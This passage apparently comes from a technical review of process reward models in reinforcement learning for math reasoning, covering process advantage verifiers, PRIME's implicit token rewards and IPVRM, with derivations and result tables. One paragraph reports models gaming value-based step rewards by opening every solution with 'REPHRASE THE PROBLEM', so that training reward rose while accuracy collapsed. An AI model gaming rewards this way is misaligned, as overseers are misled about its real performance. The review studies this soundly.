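In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues reward each step for the progress it makes, so a good step can earn credit even in a trace that ends with the wrong answer. They measure progress as the change in a second model's chance of finishing correctly from before the step to after it. The second model is called the prover policy, and a PRM that predicts this change is a process advantage verifier (PAV). They claim that training with PAVs produced models that solve problems an earlier version failed to solve in 256 attempts. This is one of the most direct claims that step rewards expand the range of problems a model can solve.

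One of its examples asks for *x* in the equations 4*x* + 3*y* = 25 and 7*x* + 6*y* = 49. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second eliminates *y* and gives *x* = 1. Suppose a weak model sometimes starts this way and sometimes writes the false equation 10*x* + 9*y* = 25, but can't finish from either start. Its own success rate is then zero after both steps, so it can't show which step is better. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it solves the problem even after the false equation. A prover of medium ability solves it only after the correct step, so its success rate is higher after that step.

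### The effective reward

Write $\pi$ for the policy under training and $\mu$ for the prover. Let $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$ be the policy's chance of success after it takes step $a_t$, which is the same as its value in the next state. The method adds the prover's advantage to the usual objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] + \alpha \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi}\left[A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

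Here $R$ is the outcome reward and $\alpha$ is the weight on progress. The states in the second term come from $d_t$, the distribution of partial solutions that a frozen copy of the current policy generates.

The first term is the ordinary objective, and its gradient multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ by $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$. The policy gradient usually has the advantage $A^\pi$ in this place, but the two differ only by the policy's value before the step. That amount is the same for every step the policy could take next. Adding it to all of them leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. In the second term the states are frozen, so only the probability of the step itself changes, and the gradient multiplies the same expression by $\alpha A^\mu$. The whole gradient is therefore

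$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) + \alpha A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\bigr)\right].$$

Setlur and colleagues call the expression in the inner brackets the effective reward. In training, the result of the finished trace (0 or 1) replaces $Q^\pi$, and the PAV supplies $A^\mu$. Their smaller model worked best with $\alpha = 5$. At that weight, a step that raises the prover's chance of success by 20 percentage points adds as much reward as a correct final answer.

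If the policy acts as its own prover, the prover's advantage only scales the expected update. Setting $\mu = \pi$ turns the effective reward into $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\pi$, which equals $(1 + \alpha)A^\pi$ plus the policy's value before the step. That value drops out as before, so the expected update is the one from the outcome reward alone, multiplied by $1 + \alpha$. Setlur and colleagues note that *VinePPO*, which estimates the current policy's own advantages with rollouts, is this special case. From their theory and a toy experiment, they expect it to gain much less than a method with a separate prover. However, the equivalence holds only for the average update, and *VinePPO* sped up training by making individual updates less noisy.

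### Choosing a prover

A simple way to build a different prover is to sample $K$ solutions from the policy and return a correct one if there is any. If the policy succeeds with probability $q$ after some step, this best-of-$K$ prover succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - q)^K$. The table applies this formula to three invented steps.

| Policy's chance of success | Progress under the policy itself | Under best-of-4 | Under best-of-32 |
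|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 2% to 6% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Rises from 20% to 30% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| Rises from 50% to 70% | 0.20 | 0.05 | practically 0 |

For the policy itself, the last step is worth five times as much as the first. For the best-of-4 prover, the first step is worth more than the last. This prover succeeds 7.8% of the time from a position where the policy succeeds 2% of the time, and 21.9% of the time once the policy's chance reaches 6%. Where the policy succeeds half the time, the prover already succeeds 94% of the time, so there is little left to gain. A small increase in the policy's chance of success produces a larger increase in the prover's when the policy's chance is below about 37%, and a smaller one above that. The best-of-32 prover still rewards progress on very hard problems, but on easier ones it succeeds from almost any position and so stops distinguishing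 between steps.

A prover that almost never succeeds has the opposite problem. If a step raises its chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03%, the reward is only 0.0002. A best-of-4 prover also gives little reward for steps toward a rare solution, because it can enlarge the policy's own advantage at most fourfold. A step that doubles a one-in-a-million chance earns about 0.000004. For a solution that rare, a useful signal would have to come from a model better than the policy at this kind of problem.

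Setlur and colleagues compared provers in a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each in several ways and retains the best extensions. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the best-of-4 prover beat both weaker and stronger best-of-*K* provers. When they used separate models as provers, the 2-billion-parameter model did best with the 9-billion prover, and the 9-billion model did best with the 27-billion prover. The 27-billion model did better with the 9-billion prover than with itself as the prover.

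In another test, the researchers tried to make a strong prover useful by rewarding it more for finishing in fewer steps, so that a partial solution that shortened the remaining work would earn credit. It still did worse than a weaker prover. They explain that a strong prover tends to ignore the policy's partial solution and start its own, which takes about as many steps from a good position as from a bad one.

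They also offer a theorem about which provers help. For a small learning rate $\eta$, and with $\alpha = 1$, it bounds the improvement in the policy's value after one idealised update from below by a constant times

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi} A^\mu(s, a) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\bigl[A^\mu(s, a)\,A^\pi(s, a)\bigr]\Bigr].$$

The variance is large when the prover rates the policy's possible steps very differently. The second part is negative when the prover tends to give higher ratings to steps from which the policy does worse. According to the theorem, a good prover distinguishes sharply between steps without its ratings conflicting too much with how well the policy does from them, and it can be weaker than the policy.

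The printed proof appears to reverse a sign, however. Expanding the same update directly gives a first-order improvement of

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi} A^\pi(s, a) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\bigl[A^\mu(s, a)\,A^\pi(s, a)\bigr]\Bigr],$$

where the variance is that of the policy's own advantages. A simple case shows why this must be so. If the policy is equally likely to succeed after either of two steps, making one of them more common can't change its success rate, however differently the prover rates them. In the example with two equations, the weak model gains nothing at first from choosing the sound step more often, since it can't finish from there.

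The prover can still help over many updates, as in the earlier argument for repeated training, but both versions of the formula describe only a single update. The case for provers that detect differences the policy can't yet use therefore depends on the experiments.

### Why each step earns only its own progress

Progress rewards have the form of potential-based shaping, which rewards increases in a fixed score of the state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping does not change which policy is best. Here the score is $\alpha$ times the prover's value.

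Over a whole trace, the intermediate values cancel, or telescope. If the trace has $T$ steps, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\mu(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)\bigr) = R - V^\mu(s_1).$$

The last value is the outcome, because the solution is finished. The first is the prover's chance of solving the problem from scratch, which no step can affect. Maximising total progress is therefore the same as maximising the outcome. Jia and colleagues prove a similar result, that the advantages of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, while using values as rewards can lead to worse behaviour.

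But the same cancellation would remove the prover's influence if training credited each step with all the progress from that step onward, as reinforcement learning normally does with rewards. The progress from step $t$ to the end adds up to $R - V^\mu(s_t)$. The subtracted value doesn't depend on which step the policy takes next, so on average the update would match the one from the outcome reward alone, apart from its size. The method avoids this by crediting each step only with its own progress, because its objective freezes the states and so ignores how a step affects later ones.

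Suppose the prover's chances of success in the earlier counting problem match the values given for the policy. The useful third step gets +0.40 when it is credited only with its own progress. If it were also credited with all later progress, it would get 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 because the trace fails.

The guarantee of potential-based shaping covers the total reward over a trace, so it doesn't strictly apply when a step's reward leaves out the progress made after it. Setlur and colleagues cite the guarantee for their effective reward, but the update they use can favour the wrong step. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time after one step and 70% after another, while the prover succeeds 30% and 40% of the time. With $\alpha = 5$, the prover's difference of 0.1 in favour of the second step counts as 0.5, which outweighs the policy's difference of 0.2 in favour of the first. The method relies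 on a prover that doesn't rank steps differently from the policy too often, and on a weight $\alpha$ tuned on held-out problems.

Rewarding the prover's value instead of its progress failed. The models learned to begin every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and then usually got the answer wrong. A prover that solves a problem 90% of the time will still solve it about 90% of the time after that line, so the line gets a value reward of about 0.9 but a progress reward of about 0. In theory, the two rewards should have the same effect in an update that compares every possible next step, because they differ by the same amount for every step. But actual training uses only sampled steps, and a large positive reward reinforces whichever step receives it. When the team used the starting model's own values as step rewards, as with ordinary rollout labels, the training reward kept rising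 while test accuracy collapsed.

Ranking partial solutions by value alone can also mislead a search. In one of the paper's examples, a beam search has room for two partial solutions. The first has a 60% chance of success, and its best two extensions have chances of 70% and 55%. The second has a 30% chance, and its best extension has 50%. A search that ranks by value keeps both extensions of the first solution, although one of them made success less likely. Adding half of each step's progress to its value gives scores of 0.75, 0.525 and 0.60, so the search keeps one extension of each solution. If the values are exact, this search accepts a slightly lower immediate chance of success in return for more variety. On MATH problems, beam search with the effective reward was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. It also matched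 beam search on values alone with about an eighth of the computation.

### Finding a hidden sequence

To test the idea without errors from a learned PAV, Setlur and colleagues built a toy task. A small network generates ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and gets an outcome reward of 1 if a hidden sequence of five tokens appears anywhere in its output. Getting only three or four of those tokens right earns no more reward than getting none.

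When the latest tokens match the start of the hidden sequence, the provers in this task give the next correct token a weight of $\gamma$ and every other token a weight of 1. A prover therefore produces the next correct token 26% of the time with $\gamma = 5$, 42% with $\gamma = 10$, and 88% with $\gamma = 100$. The team trained the starting network briefly on samples from the prover with $\gamma = 5$. That prover produces each correct token about one time in four, but needs about 800 tries on average to complete all five from a given position. Step rewards should help most in cases like this, where each step is common but the full solution is rare.

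The network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 updates when the reward included progress under the $\gamma = 10$ prover, but needed more than 10,000 with the outcome reward alone. An earlier version of the paper by Setlur and colleagues gives the first number as 350. Only provers with $\gamma$ between 8 and 15 helped. Weaker provers seldom finished the sequence even from a good start, and stronger ones finished it almost as often from a bad start as from a good one.

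The team also stopped training after 100 updates and measured how pass@N, their name for pass@k, grew with the number of samples. It grew about five times faster after training with the effective reward than after training with the outcome reward. The network trained with the effective reward had learned to write parts of the sequence, so a complete sequence was more likely to appear among many samples.

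This confirms that dense rewards can make a rare combination common when the scores are accurate. But the rule that defines the provers contains the hidden sequence, so the step rewards reveal the solution piece by piece. The judge in the AIME experiment by Clay and colleagues similarly worked from the known solution. A prover for real mathematics has to make progress without knowing the solution.

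### Training Gemma on MATH

The main experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned each model on MATH, then on its own correct solutions, a step called rejection fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore started from a policy two fine-tuning stages removed from the base model, and none of the comparisons below includes the base model.

To train a PAV, the team sampled solutions from the prover and estimated its chance of success from each intermediate point with 20 rollouts. They put extra effort into finding the first step at which a promising solution became hopeless. This gave more than 300,000 labelled partial solutions for each model. A separate 9-billion-parameter network learned to predict the labels, and the change in its prediction across a step was the progress reward.

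The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model worked better as a prover than the 9-billion-parameter one for both policies. It stayed fixed throughout training, even though the policy soon became stronger than it.

| | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy after training with progress rewards, mean of three runs | 25.8% | 55.7% |
| Gain over the starting policy | 11 points | 15 points |
| Gain over training with the outcome reward alone | about 7 points | 6 to 7 points |
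| Reduction in updates needed to match the outcome-only run | sixfold | fivefold |
| Best weight $\alpha$ | 5 | 3 |

The three runs differed by less than 0.3 points for each model size, so luck during training does not explain the gains. The test set has only 500 problems, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about four points. A gap of seven points is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. For the larger model, the paper's text reports a gain of more than seven points over the outcome reward, while its training curve shows six. The results didn't depend on finely tuning $\alpha$, since most values between 0.5 and 6 beat the outcome reward.

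The saving in computation was smaller than the sixfold reduction in updates because the PAV scored every partial solution separately. Setlur and colleagues estimate that the 2B run took about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations with the PAV, a factor of 2.4 fewer than the $5.9 \times 10^{18}$ needed with the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy.

The estimate includes the compute for reinforcement learning but apparently not for generating the PAV's training labels. Running 20 rollouts from each of 300,000 points means sampling about six million continuations. The whole 2B training run used 10,000 updates with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 traces. If the continuations averaged 200 tokens, generating them with the 2B prover would have taken roughly $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, more than the run saved. The team points out that later uses of the same PAV can spread this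 computation over several runs. For a single run, the results show faster learning per update and per training trace, but they don't establish that total compute was lower.

The choice of prover also complicates the explanation. For the 9B policy, the 2B prover, a different and weaker model, worked better than the 9B model's own fine-tuned version. This is good evidence that a weak prover can help a stronger policy. For the 2B policy, however, the best prover was the same model before rejection fine-tuning. The policy and prover must have been very similar at the start of training, so progress under the prover was nearly the same as the policy's own advantage. According to the paper's argument, such a prover should barely change the average update.

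Two explanations seem possible. The fixed prover may become more useful as training moves the policy away from it. Or the PAV may have helped mainly by replacing a noisy result for the whole trace with a steadier estimate for each step, as *VinePPO* did without a second model. A run that used accurate estimates of the policy's own advantages would distinguish between them, but the Gemma experiments don't include one.

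### Problems that 256 samples did not solve

On pass@N, the 2B model trained with progress rewards beat the one trained with the outcome reward by more than seven points at every number of samples up to 128. From 64 samples onwards, the outcome-trained model did worse than the fine-tuned model that preceded rejection fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues later found the same crossover in other models. Setlur and colleagues suggest that outcome training made the model's output less varied, while progress rewards preserved a wider range of first steps by giving credit to promising ones in failed traces.

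They then selected the test problems that the fine-tuned model had failed in all 256 attempts and gave them to the trained models. With 16 or 32 candidates per problem, the model trained with progress rewards solved substantially more of them than the model trained on outcomes. Both models still failed on most of the selected problems, with plotted success rates no higher than about 15%.

The comparison between the two trained models is the strongest part of this test. The earlier model would probably have solved some of the selected problems with more samples, since 256 failures don't rule out occasional success. That weakens the claim that it couldn't solve them, but it can't explain why one trained model solved more than the other.

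Several other features of the test make it hard to say how much reach the training added:

- According to the paper's text, the trained model had help from beam search, which discards weak partial solutions along the way. The earlier model had only independent samples. The caption of the plot describes independent samples for the trained models too, so the paper is inconsistent on a point that matters a great deal. If the search was part of the test, some of the newly solved problems may be due to the search.
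- The 256 samples came from the model before rejection fine-tuning, although reinforcement learning began after it. Some of the new solutions could have come from that intermediate stage.
- The paper lists no problems that the earlier model solved and the trained one lost. For ProRL, such losses outnumbered the gains.
- A program checked only the final answers, so the count may include faulty solutions that happened to end correctly.

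On small models, with solutions of at most 512 tokens, progress rewards preserved or found more ways of solving hard problems than outcome rewards did. These results don't show that the trained model solves problems the pretrained Gemma model could practically never solve. A test of that would draw thousands of samples from the base model, the starting policy and the trained model, all without search, and would count losses as well as gains.

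Earlier studies give some reason for caution about how far the result generalises. Setlur and colleagues report that previous attempts to use learned step scores in reinforcement learning improved on outcome rewards by only one or two percentage points. They attribute the difference to their scores measuring progress, whereas the earlier PRMs predicted correctness or value. Their own runs with value rewards collapsed, which fits that explanation.

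### Sharpening, discovery and chained skills

In a 2025 essay, Setlur and Kumar, who both worked on PAVs, largely agree with the argument that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model already does, but only under three conditions: a tight limit on solution length (below about 8,000 tokens, for example), a narrow set of training problems, and a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer. Under these conditions, a model can increase its reward just by repeating the first successful approach it samples. Its output becomes shorter and less varied, and it improves little on harder problems that need a different approach.

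The essay cites the pass@N and hard-problem results from the Gemma experiments as evidence that dense rewards can change this, so it restates the original finding without replicating it. Its conclusion that the PAV-trained model found reasoning strategies that were not in the base model goes further than the data allow, because the original test started from a fine-tuned model and stopped at 256 samples.

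The essay proposes more generally that a model reaches new behaviour when training teaches it to chain skills it already has. A model might propose an answer, check it, notice an error and try again, all within one trace. The starting model can already do each of these things, but would rarely string many of them together. This is again a rare combination of common steps, although here each step is a whole attempt or check instead of a line in a single argument.

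Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, tested the idea using only outcome rewards. They explain it with a simple model in which each attempt fails with probability $p$ and the language model always recognises a correct answer. With up to $k$ attempts in one trace, it fails with probability $p^k$. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, twenty attempts raise the chance to 88%. Extra attempts help little when the language model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because it can't choose which answer to keep.

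Countdown and long multiplication illustrate the difference. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The equation is hard to find but easy to check. When the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, its traces grew longer and its accuracy rose. Accuracy kept rising when the model was given 8 to 16 times as many tokens as in training. On long multiplication, which the model was poor at checking, the traces hardly grew, and 16 times more computation raised accuracy by at most two points. After the team fine-tuned the model to verify its multiplications, training on multiplication also produced longer traces and further gains.

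Penalties for wrong answers push the model towards longer traces. An update that makes a failed trace less likely also makes the model less likely to stop where that trace ended. Some of the lost probability goes to continuing, for instance with another check. If the longer trace then succeeds, the outcome reward reinforces it. When the team removed the penalties and only rewarded correct traces, the number of attempts per trace stopped growing and accuracy suffered. If the length limit is too short, training penalises long searches before they can succeed, and if it is too long, the updates become noisy. The full recipe therefore trains on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with 16,000.

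The team applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, already a reasoning model, and tested it on problems from two 2025 competitions, AIME and HMMT (the Harvard–MIT tournament).

| Model | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@32 | HMMT pass@1 | HMMT pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 65.2% | 22.2% | 54.9% |
| After e3 training | 43.8% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 56.1% |

In *e3*, Setlur and colleagues take the higher pass@32 as a sign that training did more than sharpen the model. But the improvement is only two points on AIME, which is less than one of its 30 problems. Chaining several attempts in each trace can also raise pass@32 without giving the model any new kind of solution, because 32 traces then contain many more than 32 attempts. The starting model might solve the same problems with more samples. The clearer gain is in single traces, where the trained model does some of the searching that previously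 required repeated sampling.

A recipe with no step scores lengthened the model's chains of attempts and raised its score at every number of samples measured. For the case for step rewards, the lack of step scores matters more than the size of the gain. By this account, a PRM is one way to reinforce the early parts of a rare combination, and a model's ability to check its own work may be another.

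## PRIME and token rewards learned from final answers

Updating a process advantage verifier during training would require repeating much of the sampling used to produce its labels. An implicit PRM takes far less compute to update because it learns a score for every token from final-answer labels, which reinforcement learning on checkable problems already produces.

### A reward from a ratio of probabilities

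The method comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and a second language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as a fixed reference. The score of a trace $y$ depends on how much more likely the trace is under the reward model than under the reference:

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

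Here $\beta$ is a small constant, and every probability is also conditional on the problem. Training treats $1/(1+e^{-r_\phi(y)})$ as the predicted probability that the final answer is correct, so it raises the scores of correct traces and lowers those of wrong ones. The probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token, and each term serves as the reward for its token.

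In the earlier counting problem, the model should subtract the overlap of 6 but adds it. Suppose the model has written "33 + 20" and is about to generate the next sign. The token rewards below use invented probabilities and $\beta = 0.05$.

| Next token | Probability under the reference | Probability under the reward model | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.046 |
| − | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.024 |

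The running total of these rewards has a precise meaning, because each model's probabilities sum to 1:

$$\sum_{i \le t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\right].$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average of the final scores the reference model would get by continuing from this point. When $\beta$ is small, the best continuations dominate this average. If one continuation in ten scores 0 and the other nine score −0.5, the running total is about −0.12, while the ordinary average is −0.45. The implicit PRM therefore scores partial solutions optimistically.

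Because of the same constraint, the scores are not calibrated probabilities of success, though they can still rank traces well. If half of the reference model's traces are correct, the reward model can at most double the probability of the correct ones on average. Their average score is then at most 0.035, or a predicted chance of success of about 51%. The scores of wrong traces can fall much further below zero.

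*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that implicit PRMs beat its baselines on MATH and took far fewer resources to develop. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels didn't improve them further. These tests measured only the reward models, so they don't show how training on their scores affects a policy.

### PRIME's training loop

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used the implicit PRM for reinforcement learning and called the method PRIME. They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fine-tuned it on 230,000 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The result served as the starting policy, the initial reward model and the fixed reference. Each iteration then runs as follows:

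1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics or programming.
2. A program checks the answers. A mathematical answer gets 1 or 0, and code gets the share of tests that it passes.
3. A filter keeps problems of medium difficulty, judged by how often the policy solved them.
4. The reward model and the reference assign a score to every token in the remaining traces.
5. The reward model takes a training step on those traces and their checked outcomes.
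6. The algorithm combines the token scores and outcomes into advantages, then updates the policy with PPO's usual limit on the size of a change.

For token $t$ of trace $i$ in a group of $K$, the advantage without discounting is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|}\bigl(r_\phi(y_s^i) - b_i\bigr) + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j),$$

where $r_o$ is the outcome reward and $b_i$ is the average token score in the other traces.

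The reward model and the reference model start out identical, so every token reward is zero at first. The two models diverge only as the reward model learns from the policy's successes and failures.

PRIME updates the reward model during training because a fixed one becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs change, and the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Cui and colleagues tested this with a PRM they had already trained on 500,000 additional examples. They paired correct traces with wrong ones and measured how often the PRM scored the correct trace higher. Its accuracy started high and gradually fell when they froze it, but rose when they updated it during training, which also improved the policy's performance.

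The best policy was trained with a reward model that began as a copy of the starting policy and used none of the extra data. Cui and colleagues suspect this worked because the copy learned only from the policy's own traces. Rescoring the traces after the reward model's update made the scores more accurate but left the training reward about the same.

### Speed and final level

The main comparison pits PRIME against the same algorithm with outcome rewards alone. The averages cover five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

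| Model | Policy updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting policy | 0 | 28.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 240 | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8% |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9% |

Cui and colleagues report that PRIME improved on the starting policy by an average of 15.1 percentage points after 592 updates. Outcome rewards alone produced a gain of 8.1 points in 240 updates. PRIME's gain was 4.1 points larger after the same number of updates, and the remaining 2.9 points came from longer training.

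The evidence that PRIME learns faster is fairly good. Cui and colleagues report that it reached the outcome-only run's final training reward in 40% as many updates. After 80 updates, its benchmark results matched those of the outcome-only run after 240. But each PRIME update takes more computation, because the method also runs the reference model and trains a second network with 7 billion parameters.

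The evidence that PRIME reaches a higher final level of performance is weaker. Its training reward was 6.9% higher at the end of the comparison, but the outcome-only run stopped there, while PRIME continued for another 352 updates. Outcome-only training might have caught up if it had also continued. On the 2024 AIME, both models solved six of the 30 problems (20.0%) after 240 updates.

PRIME's rewards also raised the average score with other reinforcement learning algorithms, though by less. It rose from 36.1% to 37.8% with GRPO, from 36.0% to 37.8% with REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method), and from 35.8% to 39.4% with PPO. With GRPO, scores fell on two of the seven benchmarks.

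Cui and colleagues also applied PRIME directly to base models. The 7-billion-parameter model overtook Qwen's instruction-tuned version on mathematics within 32 updates, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so within 16. Progress levelled off after about 50 updates, possibly because the responses had become less varied. Cui and colleagues did not measure pass@k at large k, so their results do not show whether PRIME can train a model to solve problems that the starting policy or base model practically never solves.

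### How much credit reaches each token

PRIME scores every token, but its update makes less use of the individual scores than this suggests. Each token's advantage includes the scores of all later tokens. If $v_t$ is the running total before token $t$, then

$$\sum_{s=t}^{|y|} r_\phi(y_s) = r_\phi(y) - v_t.$$

The running total depends only on earlier tokens, so it has no effect on the average update. The same would be true of the prover's values if training credited each step with all later progress. This leaves $r_\phi(y)$, a single score for the whole trace. Apart from the effect of $b_i$, which varies with the number of remaining tokens, PRIME therefore adds a learned outcome reward to the checked one. The token scores mainly affect how noisy the updates are.

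One of the paper's ablations fits this reading. With REINFORCE, Cui and colleagues compared subtracting the running total from the outcome reward ($r_o(y) - v_t$) with PRIME's usual method of adding the later token scores ($r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - v_t$). The two differ only by the score for the whole trace, $r_\phi(y)$. Average accuracy was 36.0% without the reward model, 36.6% with the running total subtracted, and 37.8% with the usual method. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as rewards than as value estimates. But the comparison also suggests that much of the benefit comes from the extra score for the whole trace, although differences this small could be noise.

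A learned outcome score can help even when a program already checks the answer. The program gives every wrong trace a 0, while the learned score may be higher for a wrong trace that more closely resembles successful work on other problems. This distinction would be most useful when every attempt at a problem fails. PRIME loses this advantage because its filter removes problems that the policy never solves.

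### Learning the value of each prefix

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that the implicit PRM's training constrains only the sum of the token scores. Suppose the trace that wrongly adds the 6 has a total score of −0.5. The training loss for this trace is the same whether the penalty falls entirely on the wrong plus sign, entirely on a harmless phrase in the first line, or equally on every token. The model may therefore base its scores on formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

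Other traces narrow the possible token scores. Two traces with the same opening must have the same token scores for that opening, even if only one of them succeeds. Correct totals for every possible trace would determine every token score. In practice, the network is trained on only a few traces per problem, and they soon diverge, so it has to generalise from limited evidence.

Gao and colleagues propose the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model, or IPVRM, which also needs only final-answer labels. It trains the average token score at every prefix, meaning every partial trace from the beginning up to some token:

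$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}.$$

Training pushes this average above a positive margin at every prefix of a correct trace, and below the corresponding negative margin at every prefix of a wrong one. A sound opening therefore gets a bad label whenever the rest of the trace goes wrong, because the label reflects only one continuation, like an estimate from a single rollout. Over many traces, good openings should more often get good labels.

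The reward for each token is then the change in the unaveraged running total when that token is added. This is the same log-ratio as in the implicit PRM, so the remedy lies in how the reward model is trained. Because of the margin and the averaging, these rewards do not measure changes in the probability of success, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

They compared how well the two reward models found errors on ProcessBench (F1 scores) and chose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to mathematics problems (average accuracy in percent).

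| Underlying model | Error-finding, implicit PRM | Error-finding, IPVRM | Choosing solutions, implicit PRM | Choosing solutions, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

IPVRM was much better at finding errors but usually only slightly better at choosing solutions. This fits the objection, since a model can learn good totals without assigning credit correctly. Text format may also matter, because the candidate solutions came from the same fine-tuned policy as the reward model's training data, while ProcessBench presents solutions in an unfamiliar format. Among the Qwen models, IPVRM's advantage in finding errors shrank from 13.7 points to 3.4 as model size increased.

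For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues added IPVRM's token rewards to GRPO's outcome advantage. They also trained policies with PRIME, which gives a second test of that method. The figures are average accuracies in percent over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting policy | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
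| GRPO, outcome reward only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| GRPO with IPVRM and unsampled tokens | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

PRIME beat GRPO by less than a point on the Qwen models and did worse than GRPO on both Llama models. Its advantage in the original experiments may therefore depend on the model or the training setup. IPVRM did better than outcome rewards on all four models, though the gains on the Llama models were tiny.

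Updating the reward model during training was also more complicated than in PRIME. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, simply training IPVRM on new traces soon reduced its accuracy almost to chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. Gao and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced labels, because nearly all attempts at an easy problem are correct. They corrected this by adjusting for each problem's difficulty and giving rare outcomes more weight. If seven of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1/8 and the failure gets 7/8, so the seven successes together count as much as the one failure. PRIME's filter serves a similar purpose by keeping problems with both successes and failures.

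This correction accounts for much of IPVRM's advantage as a reward. With updates to unsampled tokens, the small Qwen model averaged 14.7% with the implicit PRM, 15.4% with IPVRM, and 16.7% with IPVRM and balanced updates. Balancing added 1.3 points, more than the 0.7 gained by changing from total scores to prefix values.

### Likely tokens that the model did not sample

A reward model that is itself a language model can score every possible next token at once, without further rollouts. Gao and colleagues use this in Distribution-Level RL (DistRL), which also updates other tokens the policy could have written at each position in a sampled trace.

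If the policy has written "33 + 20" and then samples a plus sign, DistRL can also reinforce the minus sign. As the table shows, this raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

However, DistRL does little for unlikely tokens. It ignores every token whose probability under the current policy falls below a set minimum, because Gao and colleagues regard the scores of such tokens as noise. It also weights each remaining token's update by that token's probability. A token with a probability of 2% would appear in about one in 50 ordinary samples at that position, whereas DistRL includes it every time at a fiftieth of the weight. With the same scores, the average update is about the same as with ordinary sampling, but it varies less.

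DistRL could still make a rare combination of fairly likely tokens more common by making the right choice at each position more likely. This would require accurate scores for tokens that begin untested continuations. Gao and colleagues checked 2,500 such tokens by running one rollout from each. The correlation between token reward and success was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero at that sample size. Even good scores might correlate weakly with success, because a single token rarely decides the outcome and a single rollout is noisy. The running total of token rewards predicted success better, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

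Gao and colleagues measured average accuracy over eight attempts per problem, which estimates pass@1 with less noise than a single attempt. They did not report pass@k at large k for the trained policies. Their best-of-64 results measure how well the reward model chooses among solutions.

### Errors that later steps repair

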